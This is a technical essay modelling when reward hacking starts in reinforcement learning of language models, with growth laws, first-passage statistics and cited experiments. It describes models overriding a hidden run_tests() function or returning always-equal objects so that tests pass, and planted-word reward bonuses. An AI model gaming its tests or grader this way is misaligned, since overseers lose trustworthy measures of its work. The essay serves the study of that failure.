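# When does a reward hack begin? First-passage, barrier-escape, nucleation and origin-fixation models of sudden onset in reinforcement learning

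## What exactly is being timed when a reward hack starts suddenly?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model earns a high reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming and mathematics, the grader is usually a program, such as a suite of tests, because it can grade millions of attempts, more than people have time to read. The grade has to be measurable, so it is always simpler than the intention behind it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company research post, attributes reward hacking to the gap between the two.

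A model can train for a long time with almost no hacking and then, within a few dozen steps, do little else. In the experiments at Prime Intellect, a small language model received a hidden bonus whenever an arbitrary word appeared in its prose, and the share of answers containing the word rose from near zero to about half over roughly 20 steps. Physicists, chemists and geneticists have mathematical models for events that happen abruptly after a long wait, and four families of these models look applicable here. Smooth growth can also look sudden on a plot, so abruptness alone is weak evidence that they apply. Any such model also needs an event to time, and "the hack started" can refer to at least three different events.

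### One step of training

The running example is a small and fairly clean case. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about four billion parameters, trains on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each prompt says that the environment will evaluate the solution by calling a function, `run_tests()`, but doesn't show the function. The flaw is that an answer can define its own `run_tests()`, which replaces the real one. If the replacement checks nothing, any solution passes. Nobody tells the model that this is possible.

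The training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. At each step the policy (the model, seen as a probability distribution over what it will do) produces 16 complete attempts at the same problem. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The environment then scores every rollout. In the version of this environment that Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used, code that compiles earns 0.5 points, and code that passes earns 3 more, whether it passes the full tests or only the tests that the model wrote for itself. Next comes the comparison within the group:

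$$A_r = \frac{q_r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $q_r$ is the score of rollout $r$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group, and $A_r$ is the rollout's advantage. Finally, the update makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Each step processes sixteen problems together, for a total of 256 rollouts.

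How strongly an update reinforces a hack depends heavily on the other rollouts in its group. If the problem is too hard for the model, so that fifteen rollouts compile but fail and one overrides the tests, the hack scores 3.5 against 0.5 for the rest. Its advantage is about +3.9, while each failure gets −0.26 (own calculation). If eight of those fifteen had instead solved the problem honestly, they would also earn 3.5, and the hack's advantage would shrink to about +0.9. If all sixteen override the tests, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

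Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of rollouts, which is the base rate, $p_0$. In every observed run with the loophole open and no intervention, hacks overtook correct answers at around steps 80 to 100. After 200 steps, the models hacked about 79% of the time in a separate evaluation.

### Three clocks

Discovery time is the training step at which the first rollout containing the hack comes up. In the running example it is probably very early. At a base rate of 0.09%, a batch of 256 rollouts contains at least one hack or attempt with probability

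$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^{256} \approx 0.21.$$

The first attempt should therefore arrive after about five steps on average, and the chance of waiting longer than 20 steps is about 1% (own calculation, which treats rollouts as independent and the base rate as constant). The first hack that earns a reward may come somewhat later, since the 0.09% includes failed attempts. Even so, most of the 80 to 100 steps seem to come after discovery.

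A larger model shows a similar gap. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with three known loopholes in the tests. A sample answer from step 40 already uses one of these loopholes, returning an object whose equality check is always true. Sustained hacking, by their definition, began near step 164, so the delay of roughly 120 steps was not a wait for the first hack.

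The second clock measures establishment, the point at which the hack has become common enough that chance is unlikely to remove it. A single hack in a single group can easily be lost. The update strengthens it on that problem, but the next batch holds other problems, so the hack may not come up again for several steps, and the updates in between can push the policy away from it. One pass over all 992 problems takes 62 steps, so by step 100 the average problem has come up fewer than two times (own calculation). Hacks can fill the batches by then only if what the model learns on one problem carries over to the others. Deng and colleagues build this kind of carry-over into their training simulator.

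Establishment is also the hardest of these events to observe, because an ordinary training log doesn't record it. We could define it as the first step from which, say, 95% of runs end up hacking when many copies of that step's checkpoint are trained further, each with fresh random sampling.

Onset is what people normally report. If $H_t$ is the share of rollouts at step $t$ that contain the hack, then onset at a threshold $\tau$ is

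$$t_\tau = \min\{t : H_t \ge \tau\},$$

and $t_{50}$ is the special case where the threshold is one half. This clock is easy to read, but its reading adds together the wait for discovery, any false starts before establishment, and the growth up to the threshold. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, draw a related distinction between how quickly training finds a flaw and how rapidly it then amplifies the behaviour. They use the onset time to measure the former, however, and an onset time already has some amplification in it.

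### The threshold is a convention

Researchers use different thresholds for onset. Deng and colleagues use half of all rollouts. Beigi and colleagues require at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, which guards against a single unusual reading. The running example requires more hacks than correct answers within a step, so its threshold depends on how often the model answers correctly. About a fifth of the untrained model's rollouts on these problems are correct, and at that rate the threshold is passed once hacks exceed a fifth of rollouts. If the model has become better at honest programming by then, the threshold is higher.

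Wang and colleagues test how much the measured onset depends on the choice of thresholds. In their setup, a language model grades open-ended answers, and the researchers add a known bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They declare an onset when the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature each pass a threshold. They repeat the measurement with twelve pairs of thresholds. In one run, all twelve onsets fall between steps 91 and 95. In the run that rewarded a particular output format, they range from step 301 to step 443.

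The difference comes from the speed of the rise. In every hacking run except the format run, the feature spread quickly once it had taken hold. Qwen3-4B produces that format in only 66% of trials even when the prompt explicitly asks for it. The choice of threshold barely changes the onset date when the rise is steep, but practically determines it when the rise is slow.

A low threshold is also sensitive to noise. With 256 rollouts per step, it takes six hacks to reach 2%. A policy whose true hacking rate is 1% will produce six or more by chance in about one step out of 22 (own calculation), so a run could record an "onset" although nothing has changed. A high threshold avoids this but includes more of the growth phase.

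The measured onset depends on what counts as a hack as well as on the threshold. The running example counts a rollout as a hack only if the code passes the model's own tests and fails the real ones. Deng and colleagues also count certain failed attempts, and correct solutions that come with a harmful `run_tests()`. In the evaluation after training, a further 14% of answers were correct but still defined a test function. On the same run, the wider label can't give a later $t_{50}$ and may well give an earlier one.

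### Ten invented runs

Once there is a rule for onset, repeated runs give a list of onset times. The standard terms for describing them come from survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. In an invented example, ten runs have onsets at steps 70, 78, 82, 86, 90, 92, 96, 100, 106 and 120.

The survival function $S(t)$ is the probability that onset has not happened by step $t$. Eight of the ten runs are still waiting after step 80 and five after step 90, so the estimates are $S(80) = 0.8$ and $S(90) = 0.5$. The hazard is the probability that onset happens in the next step, given that it has not happened yet:

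$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T > t-1) = 1 - \frac{S(t)}{S(t-1)}$$

where $T$ is the onset time. With only ten runs the hazard at any single step is mostly zero, so it helps to group the steps.

| Steps | Runs still waiting at the start | Onsets | Onsets as a share of waiting runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 61–70 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 71–80 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 81–90 | 8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 91–100 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
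| 101–120 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The hazard rises with the step count. A run that has reached step 90 without hacking is much nearer to onset than a run at step 60, so someone watching the step counter would have reason to worry more as the run continued.

A memoryless process, by contrast, has a constant hazard, so $S(t) = (1-h)^t$ and the time already waited does not help predict the time left. With the same average of 92 steps, about 10% of the runs still waiting would reach onset in every ten-step window, whether at step 1 or step 300. Nearly half of all runs would reach onset by step 60. The chance that none of ten would do so is about 1 in 700 (own calculation), so even a list this short can be strong evidence against a constant hazard.

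The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, summarizes this contrast in one number. The invented runs have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 14.5, so their CV is 0.16. An exponential distribution, the continuous version of the memoryless case, has a CV of 1.

Onset times can have a low CV even when discovery is purely random. Suppose discovery is memoryless with a chance of 0.21 per step, as in the estimate above, and growth to the threshold then always takes exactly 85 steps. The discovery times have a CV of about 0.89, but the onset times have a CV of about 0.05 (own calculation), because the fixed delay raises the mean without changing the spread. Anyone testing a model therefore has to specify whether they are using discovery times or onset times.

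A censored run ended before onset, so only a lower bound on its onset time is known. If the ten invented runs had all stopped at step 100, the last two would be censored. Leaving them out lowers the mean from 92 to about 87. Recording 100 for both gives a mean of 89 and lowers the CV from 0.16 to 0.12, which makes the process look more regular than it is. Deng and colleagues record the final step for such runs. This does little harm to the medians they report if fewer than half of the runs are censored, but it would distort a CV. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the survival function, which counts a censored run among the waiting runs until the step where it ends and leaves it out afterwards.

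Censoring depends on the threshold too. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, the word had reached 47.7% of answers when training ended at step 100. That run is censored if the threshold is one half but has an ordinary onset time if the threshold is a quarter.

A harder case is a run that would never have hacked. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models an arithmetic puzzle with an editable test file, and counted an answer as a hack when it passed the tests without solving the puzzle. Six of the eight never learned to hack under direct reinforcement learning. Some of them were evidently close to doing so. After fine-tuning on example solutions, about 1.2% of which contained hacks, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B went on to peak at hacking rates of 80 to 90%, though Llama 3.1-8B still stayed near zero. When a log ends without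 a hack, we can't tell from it whether the run would have hacked later or never would have under those conditions. If a real share of runs would never have hacked, the mean onset time doesn't exist.

### What a model of onset has to predict

A recipe is everything fixed before a run: the starting model, the prompts and their order, the learning rate, and the number of rollouts. Two runs of the same recipe still differ, because rollouts are random samples and an early sample affects every later update. So each recipe $R$ has a distribution of onset times, $p(t_{50} \mid R)$, which Deng and colleagues set out to predict before anyone runs the recipe.

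The runs in such a distribution should all share the same recipe. Pooling runs with different prompt orders, for instance, mixes chance with real differences between recipes and can inflate the CV. The starting model can matter even more. Beigi and colleagues took a model that already hacked, trained it for 80 steps on the complete tests until its hacking rate fell to 3%, and then restored the flawed tests. Hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps from the original starting point.

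The four families of models, all borrowed from other fields, offer ways to work out how onset times are distributed over repeated runs of a given recipe. First-passage models go back to 1915, when Erwin Schrödinger and Marian Smoluchowski separately worked out how long a drifting, jittering particle takes to first reach a given level. Barrier-escape models build on Hendrik Kramers's 1940 work on chemical reactions, which calculated how often thermal noise carries a particle out of an energy well. Nucleation theory took shape in the 1920s and 1930s, as Max Volmer, Richard Becker and others tried to explain how the first droplets form in a vapour that is ready to condense. Origin-fixation models come from population genetics, where J. B. S. Haldane estimated in 1927 the chance that a single new beneficial mutation escapes early extinction.

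## Could the onset be sudden without any rare event?

The onset may be sudden without any rare event. In the null model, the policy hacks at a low rate from the start, and training makes the hack more common by the same rule at every step. If this model produces a long flat stretch in the hack rate followed by a steep rise, then a curve of that shape is not evidence of a lucky discovery or a crossed barrier.

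### Three growth laws

Take a policy with only two actions, hacking and not hacking, where the hack earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A softmax, the usual last stage of a language model, turns a score $z$ into the hack's probability $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{dz}{dt}.$$

The score $z$ equals the log-odds of hacking, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is about −7 at the running example's base rate of 0.09% and 0 when $p$ is one half. Training adjusts $z$, so the growth of the hack depends on how fast the algorithm moves $z$ when $p$ is small.

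Plain policy gradient climbs the expected reward, which in this model is simply $p$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so $dz/dt = \eta\,p(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is a speed constant that includes the learning rate. The factor $p(1-p)$ therefore enters twice, first because a rare hack seldom comes up in the rollouts and again because the softmax is nearly flat at its ends:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^2 \qquad \text{(plain law)}$$

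*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this drawback with a game of matching pennies. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. By the time tails becomes the right answer, the learner has made it so improbable that its score rises only slowly.

For a reward of 0 or 1 and a very large group, the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it cancels part of the slowdown:

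$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2} \qquad \text{(square-root law)}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives this equation for GRPO with an error-free grader. The paper tracks the share of wrong answers as it falls, but the equation is symmetric, so the same curve describes a rewarded hack as it rises. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) reaches the same result by showing that, in the idealized large-group case, GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$.

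Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the algorithm climb the log-odds themselves, as Davis and Recht also point out. Then $z$ rises at a constant speed:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p) \qquad \text{(replicator law)}$$

This is the two-action case of the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which any strategy that does better than average grows in proportion to its current share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats it as the limit of certain policy updates as the step size goes to zero. But ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax has a different limit. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the replicator equation appears only with natural gradient ascent, which measures step size by how much the policy's probabilities change.

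Integrating each equation from $p_0$ to one half gives the waiting time $T$:

| Law | $\eta T$, exact | For small $p_0$ | At $p_0$ = 0.09% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | $\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$ | $\ln(1/p_0)$ | 7.0 |
| Square-root | $\frac{2(1-2p_0)}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$ | $2/\sqrt{p_0}$ | 67 |
| Plain | $\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$ | $1/p_0$ | 1,124 |

The laws differ in how the wait depends on the base rate. Making the hack a hundred times rarer adds 4.6 units to the replicator wait, multiplies the square-root wait by ten and multiplies the plain wait by a hundred. The numbers in the last column (own calculation) are not in training steps, and $\eta$ may differ between laws, so 7 against 1,124 doesn't mean that one algorithm is 160 times faster.

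### Why smooth growth looks like a jump

The next table shows the steps at which a hack passes different levels under each law (own calculation). Each law's speed is set so that a hack starting at 0.09% reaches 50% at step 90, the middle of the range in the running example.

| Law | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 31 | 62 | 90 | 118 |
| Square-root | 63 | 83 | 90 | 97 |
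| Plain | 81 | 89 | 90 | 91 |

All three curves look flat and then rise steeply. Going from 0.09% to about 50% takes nine doublings, and the first six only bring the hack to 6%, which is hard to see on an ordinary plot. Under the replicator law, each early doubling takes equally long. Under the square-root law, each takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and under plain gradient ascent, half as long. Plain gradient ascent therefore gives the most abrupt onset of the three: the hack stays below 1% for 81 steps, then later rises from 10% to 90% in about two steps.

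Prime Intellect found that in every hacking run, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of takeoff, when the rewarded word was in 34 to 58% of answers. This isn't evidence for a special moment, because smooth growth would produce the same peak. The variance of a yes-or-no behaviour is greatest when it occurs half the time, however it reached that frequency, and the growth rate also peaks at one half under all three laws.

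Plotting the log-odds would separate the laws better, since the replicator law gives a straight line and the other two bend upwards. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found nearly straight lines in real training. They followed the log-probabilities of tokens over training in 13 setups, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and straight lines typically explained more than 70% of the variation. For a rare behaviour, a linear log-probability would mean exponential growth, as in the replicator law. But these results are weak support for exponential growth of a rare hack, because the tokens came from text that the starting model had written itself, and the paper explains the straight lines by noisy rewards that reinforce frequent patterns while rare ones are very hard to learn. In its theory, the size of the update also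 scales with $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. That factor stays between 0.5 and 2 for success rates of 20 to 80%, but it is 0.03 at a rate of 0.09%.

### Small groups slow a rare hack down

The square-root law assumes a very large group. With 16 rollouts and a base rate of 0.09%, about 98.6% of groups contain no hack (own calculation). If all the rollouts in such a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group is silent. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the probability of a silent group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts per group.

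Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update for any group size. In the two-action model, a group with $k$ rewarded rollouts pushes $z$ up by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Averaging over the random number $k$ gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}.$$

While $pG$ is well below 1, almost every group with any signal holds exactly one hack. Such groups come up with probability of about $Gp$, and each contributes $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so

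$$\frac{dz}{dt} \approx \eta\,p\sqrt{G-1}, \qquad \eta T \approx \frac{1}{p_0\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

The lone hack has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which *sGPO* (2026) identifies as the largest a successful rollout can get. In a group of 16, this is the 3.9 from the running example. Even this advantage doesn't make up for how rarely the hack appears, so the wait again scales with $1/p_0$, as in the plain law, except that a larger group shortens it. The square-root law applies only when groups typically contain several hacks.

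For a base rate of 0.09% and groups of 16, integrating the exact sum gives a wait of 297 units, compared with 67 for very large groups (own calculation). Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per group would roughly halve the wait. The takeoff is also steeper with groups of 16 than with very large groups. If the curve for groups of 16 reaches one half at step 90, it passes 1% at step 80 and 10% at step 88.

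Group size has this effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, has an average update of $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$, which is almost the same for 16 rollouts as for 64.

*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) presents a different model of GRPO that seems to contradict this. It finds that the average training curve doesn't depend on group size to leading order, and reports agreement across three models and two group sizes. But the model is an expansion around the end point of training, where rewarded answers are common, and it assumes groups large enough for sampling errors to average out. Neither condition holds for a hack that appears in one group out of seventy. The model does have a slow start, caused by the optimizer's momentum, but at the common momentum setting of 0.9 this lasts roughly ten steps (own calculation, ignoring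 delays between sampling and updating), so it can't explain a wait of 80 steps.

Honest success matters as well. If rollouts without the hack also earn the reward with probability $s$, the standard deviation no longer shrinks as the hack becomes rarer. It stays near $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. The equation that Rad and colleagues give for graders that make mistakes covers this case once the labels are changed. It implies

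$$\eta T \approx \frac{1}{p_0}\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

for large groups (own calculation), again proportional to $1/p_0$. The square-root law therefore needs large groups and a hack that causes most of the differences in reward. The running example has groups of 16, and about a fifth of its early rollouts are correct, so I would expect something nearer to the plain law there, at least until hacks are common.

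These equations also describe averages. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when a group's signal comes from one success, the update is noisy because it depends on a single sampled answer. Individual runs will therefore scatter around the curve.

### A rough test with planted words

Prime Intellect measured both base rates and waiting times in runs (May 2026) that each rewarded one word in stories about an ancient forest. Each run trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. "Whisper" appeared in 84% of stories before training, so there was no waiting time to measure for that word.

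The last three columns give the observed steps divided by the exact waiting times above (own calculation). If a law is right and $\eta$ is the same in every run, its column should be constant.

| Word | Base rate | Steps to 50% | Replicator | Square-root | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.66 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
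| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | over 15 | over 2.0 | over 0.15 |

The replicator column more than triples from top to bottom, so rare words took longer than the replicator law predicts. The plain column falls to about a fifth of its starting value, so they took less time than the plain law predicts. The square-root column is the steadiest. A power-law fit of the wait against the base rate, using the four runs that reached one half, gives $p_0^{-0.47}$. Over the same four base rates, the exact formulas give exponents of −0.26 for the replicator law, −0.54 for the square-root law and −0.93 for the plain law (own calculation).

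Prime Intellect interprets the same numbers differently. Above a base rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saves 3 to 5 steps, which is the replicator pattern. Below 1%, it argues, an early "search" phase takes up most of the time. If searching means waiting for the first example, that phase should be short. With 128 rollouts per step, the first "Tuesday" should appear after five or six steps on average (own calculation), but that run took more than 100. The square-root law fits the whole range acceptably without a separate phase.

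The law fits better than it should, though. Even if all 128 rollouts had formed a single group, the expected number of hits per group would have been 0.6 for "ocean", 0.4 for "copper" and 0.2 for "Tuesday", too few for the law to apply. If each group had 16 rollouts, which is only a guess, the corrected ratios would be 1.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and over 0.57 (own calculation), a clear downward drift. I don't know why the simpler formula does better. Learning that carries over between contexts could contribute, or the agreement could be luck.

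Luck is a serious possibility with this data. Prime Intellect reports no repeats, and the base rates match 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 hits in 640 samples. A single hit in 640 is compatible with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.9%, which puts the square-root prediction for "Tuesday" between 21 and 318 units (own calculation, 95% interval). Prime Intellect also doesn't state in the post how the training code normalized advantages, and the choice between the three laws depends on that normalization.

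The words differ in how much they change the stories, as well as in their base rates. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model wrote, and nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points ("iron" rose by 20). "Copper" fitted into the existing stories with almost no such side effects. If two words are equally rare, the one that requires a different kind of story may well spread more slowly.

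The environment also mixes the hidden reward with a visible one for following instructions, and this alone can change the wait by a factor of two. A separate set of runs used the same prompts and the same hidden word, "silver", but varied the scoring of the visible task. "Silver" appeared in half of all answers after 38 steps when the visible reward was practically unreachable, after 47 or 51 when the model earned it in full from the start, and after 58 or 77 when the model could gradually improve it. That spread is wider than the whole square-root column. I think the planted words are moderate evidence against the pure replicator law for rare hacks, and at most weak evidence for the square-root law.

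### A long wait needs neither noise nor a barrier

In the two-action model, a rare hack sits on a plateau, where more hacking always means more reward but the slope is tiny at first. At a barrier, reward first falls as the policy moves toward the hack, so small improvements push the policy back to where it came from. The two look the same on a reward curve. In the terms of *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, leaving a plateau means leaving an unstable rest point. A policy with $p$ exactly 0 stays there because there is no hacking to reinforce, but from any $p$ above 0, however small, the average update increases $p$.

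How long can a plateau last? Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove that the wait can be astronomically long under conditions that seem favourable. The algorithm gets exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. It begins with every action equally likely and with training spread evenly over all starting states, and no state has more than three actions. They then construct a task on which plain softmax policy gradient needs at least

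$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall from the best possible value down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of moves ahead that still matter, and it sits in an exponent of an exponent.

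The construction is a chain of states with delayed rewards. From the third key state onwards, the number of steps each one takes is at least about the number for the key state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, a wait of 100 steps at one state would become 1,000 two places later, about 32,000 two places after that, and 5.6 million after another two (own calculation). Earlier work had shown that, with the learning rates used in the proof, the policy's value never falls from one update to the next and the algorithm eventually reaches the optimum. So the policy never has to become worse on the way, and the delay comes entirely from slopes that are too shallow.

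This chain was constructed as a worst case and has little in common with a language model overriding its tests. Natural policy gradient also avoids the problem, with a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states. Still, the theorem shows that a very long wait doesn't imply a barrier or a rare accident.

Deep reinforcement learning has less contrived ways to produce plateaus. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, trace some of them to the learner generating its own training data. What it already does well dominates the data, and in a network with shared weights this can force it to learn one thing at a time, with a plateau before each. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a similar sequence in language models, where training first reinforces answers that are already likely, and a better but initially unlikely answer may become more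 likely only after those have stopped improving. A hack could be delayed in the same way until honest learning slows down. This would fit the "silver" runs, where the takeoff came latest when the visible reward still had room to improve.

Under the null model with exact gradients, every run of a recipe would reach one half at the same step, so the CV of the onset times would be zero. The hazard would be zero until that step and then jump to one, whereas a memoryless process has a constant hazard. If the null model held for real runs, all of the spread in onset times would have to come from sampling noise.

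## What does a first-passage model predict?

A first-passage time is the first moment at which a random process reaches a set level. *A study of first-passage time minimization via Q-learning in heated gridworlds* (Larchenko, Osinenko and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a market price reaching the threshold for buying or selling. Discovery time and onset time are both first-passage times. Discovery happens when the count of hacks sampled so far reaches one, and onset happens when the share of rollouts with the hack first reaches the chosen threshold. The two times need separate models because a count that only has to reach one behaves very differently from a quantity that has to rise a long way.

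### Waiting for the first hack

Suppose each step draws $n$ independent rollouts, and each contains the hack with probability $p_0$. A step then contains at least one hack with probability $q = 1-(1-p_0)^n$, which is close to $np_0$ when $np_0$ is small. The discovery time $D$ follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(D=t) = (1-q)^{t-1}q, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{q}, \qquad \text{CV} = \sqrt{1-q}.$$

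The hazard is $q$ at every step, so the wait is memoryless. For a rare hack, the distribution of waiting times is nearly exponential and its CV is close to 1.

In the running example, $q$ is 0.21, as calculated earlier, so the mean wait for discovery is 4.9 steps (the shortcut $1/(np_0)$ gives 4.3). This is about a twentieth of the wait for onset. For discovery alone to take 85 steps on average, the base rate would need to be about 0.005%, roughly twenty times lower than the measured rate (own calculation).

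The picture changes quickly as the base rate falls (own calculation, 256 rollouts per step):

| Base rate | Hacks per step | Mean discovery time | Runs with a discovery within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.23 | 5 steps | nearly all |
| 0.01% | 0.026 | 40 steps | 99% |
| 0.001% | 0.0026 | 390 steps | 40% |
| 0.0001% | 0.00026 | 3,900 steps | 5% |

At a probability of one in a million, when a run finds the hack depends mostly on chance. One run in twenty finds it within 200 steps, and one in twenty still has not found it after 11,700. Someone who trains twenty runs for 200 steps each should expect one of them to find the hack, and may well attribute this to something unusual about that run rather than to chance.

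*Investigating reward hacking*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes reinforcement learning runs in which models learned to hack "very slowly, if at all" unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The base rate of hacking may have been very low, or hacks may have come up regularly but become more common only slowly. Searching the saved rollouts for the first hack would distinguish these two explanations.

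#### Very low base rates are hard to measure

If 10,000 samples contain no hack, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% (95% upper limit). With 256 rollouts per step, the mean time to the first hack could be anything from 13 steps to infinity (own calculation).

In another study, EleutherAI tried to get around this with importance sampling. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, then weighted each exploit by how likely the model was to write that text by itself. They tested the method on a model learning exploits from worked examples rather than reinforcement learning. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, whereas direct sampling gave 2.9 in 10,000. With 256 rollouts per step, the first rate would imply a discovery after 1.3 million steps and the second after 14 (own calculation).

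The method failed because its starting texts were about exploiting the problem, and most early exploits didn't come from such reasoning. Of the 56 exploits that EleutherAI examined at checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no exploit-related word in the reasoning. The first hack in a run may therefore be an accident in the code that occurs long before the model appears to search for a flaw.

#### The order of the problems matters too

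The geometric law also assumes that every step has the same chance of a hack. Deng and colleagues sampled the untrained model 1,024 times on each problem of the running example, and used the results to build training orders that put the most hack-prone problems first or last. The discovery hazard falls over training when those problems come first and rises when they come last. Even in a random order, discovery is slower when hacks are concentrated in a few problems. If 1% of problems had a base rate of 9% and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.09%, but the mean discovery time would be 8.5 steps instead of 4.9 (own calculation).

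Two findings by Deng and colleagues show that discovery explains little of the onset time in their setting. If discovery accounted for most of it, doubling the base rate should roughly halve the onset time, but a policy with a higher initial hacking rate can take substantially longer to reach a rate of one half. They also found that more rollouts per problem can bring onset forward, and they suggest that a larger sample makes discovery more likely. At a base rate of 0.09%, however, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem shortens the mean discovery time only from 4.9 to 1.7 steps (own calculation). If onset moves by much more than three steps, the larger groups must also speed up what happens after discovery.

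### Drift and noise after discovery

Even at a constant base rate, 90 steps of the running example would contain about 21 hacks. If the policy switches at the 21st hack, the onset time is the sum of 21 random waits, and its CV is about $1/\sqrt{21} = 0.22$ (own calculation). A single wait has a CV near 1, but short and long waits partly cancel in the sum.

The standard first-passage model is a continuous version of this idea. It treats the log-odds of hacking as a random walk towards a threshold at distance $a$. Each step has mean $v$, called the drift, and variance $\sigma^2$. A constant drift corresponds to the replicator growth law above. In the running example, $a = 7.0$ is the distance in log-odds from 0.09% to one half.

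The time of the first crossing then has the density

$$f(t) = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\left[-\frac{(a-vt)^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right].$$

After $t$ steps the walk has a normal distribution with mean $vt$ and variance $\sigma^2 t$. The formula takes the density of that distribution at the threshold and multiplies it by $a/t$, which corrects for walks that had already crossed earlier. The result is called the inverse Gaussian distribution. As *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017) explains, the name is due to the statistician Tweedie: the Gaussian describes the position at a fixed time, and its "inverse" describes the time at a fixed position. For positive drift, the crossing is certain to happen eventually, and

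$$\text{mean} = \frac{a}{v}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{a\sigma^2}{v^3}, \qquad \text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{av}}.$$

A rough argument gives the same variance. The walk takes about $a/v$ steps to cover the distance, and in that time the noise adds up to about $\sigma\sqrt{a/v}$. At speed $v$, an error of that size shifts the arrival time by about $\sigma\sqrt{a/v}/v$ steps, and squaring this gives a variance of $a\sigma^2/v^3$.

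For a mean of 90 steps, the drift has to be 0.078 per step. The spread then depends only on the noise (own calculation):

| Noise per step, σ | CV | 5% of runs cross by step | Half by step | 95% by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.16 | 68 | 89 | 115 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 44 | 83 | 158 |
| 0.74 | 1.00 | 17 | 61 | 263 |

The 21 equal pushes fit this model. If each hack adds 0.34 to the log-odds and hacks arrive at a rate of 0.23 per step, the drift is 0.078, the noise is 0.16 and the CV is again 0.22.

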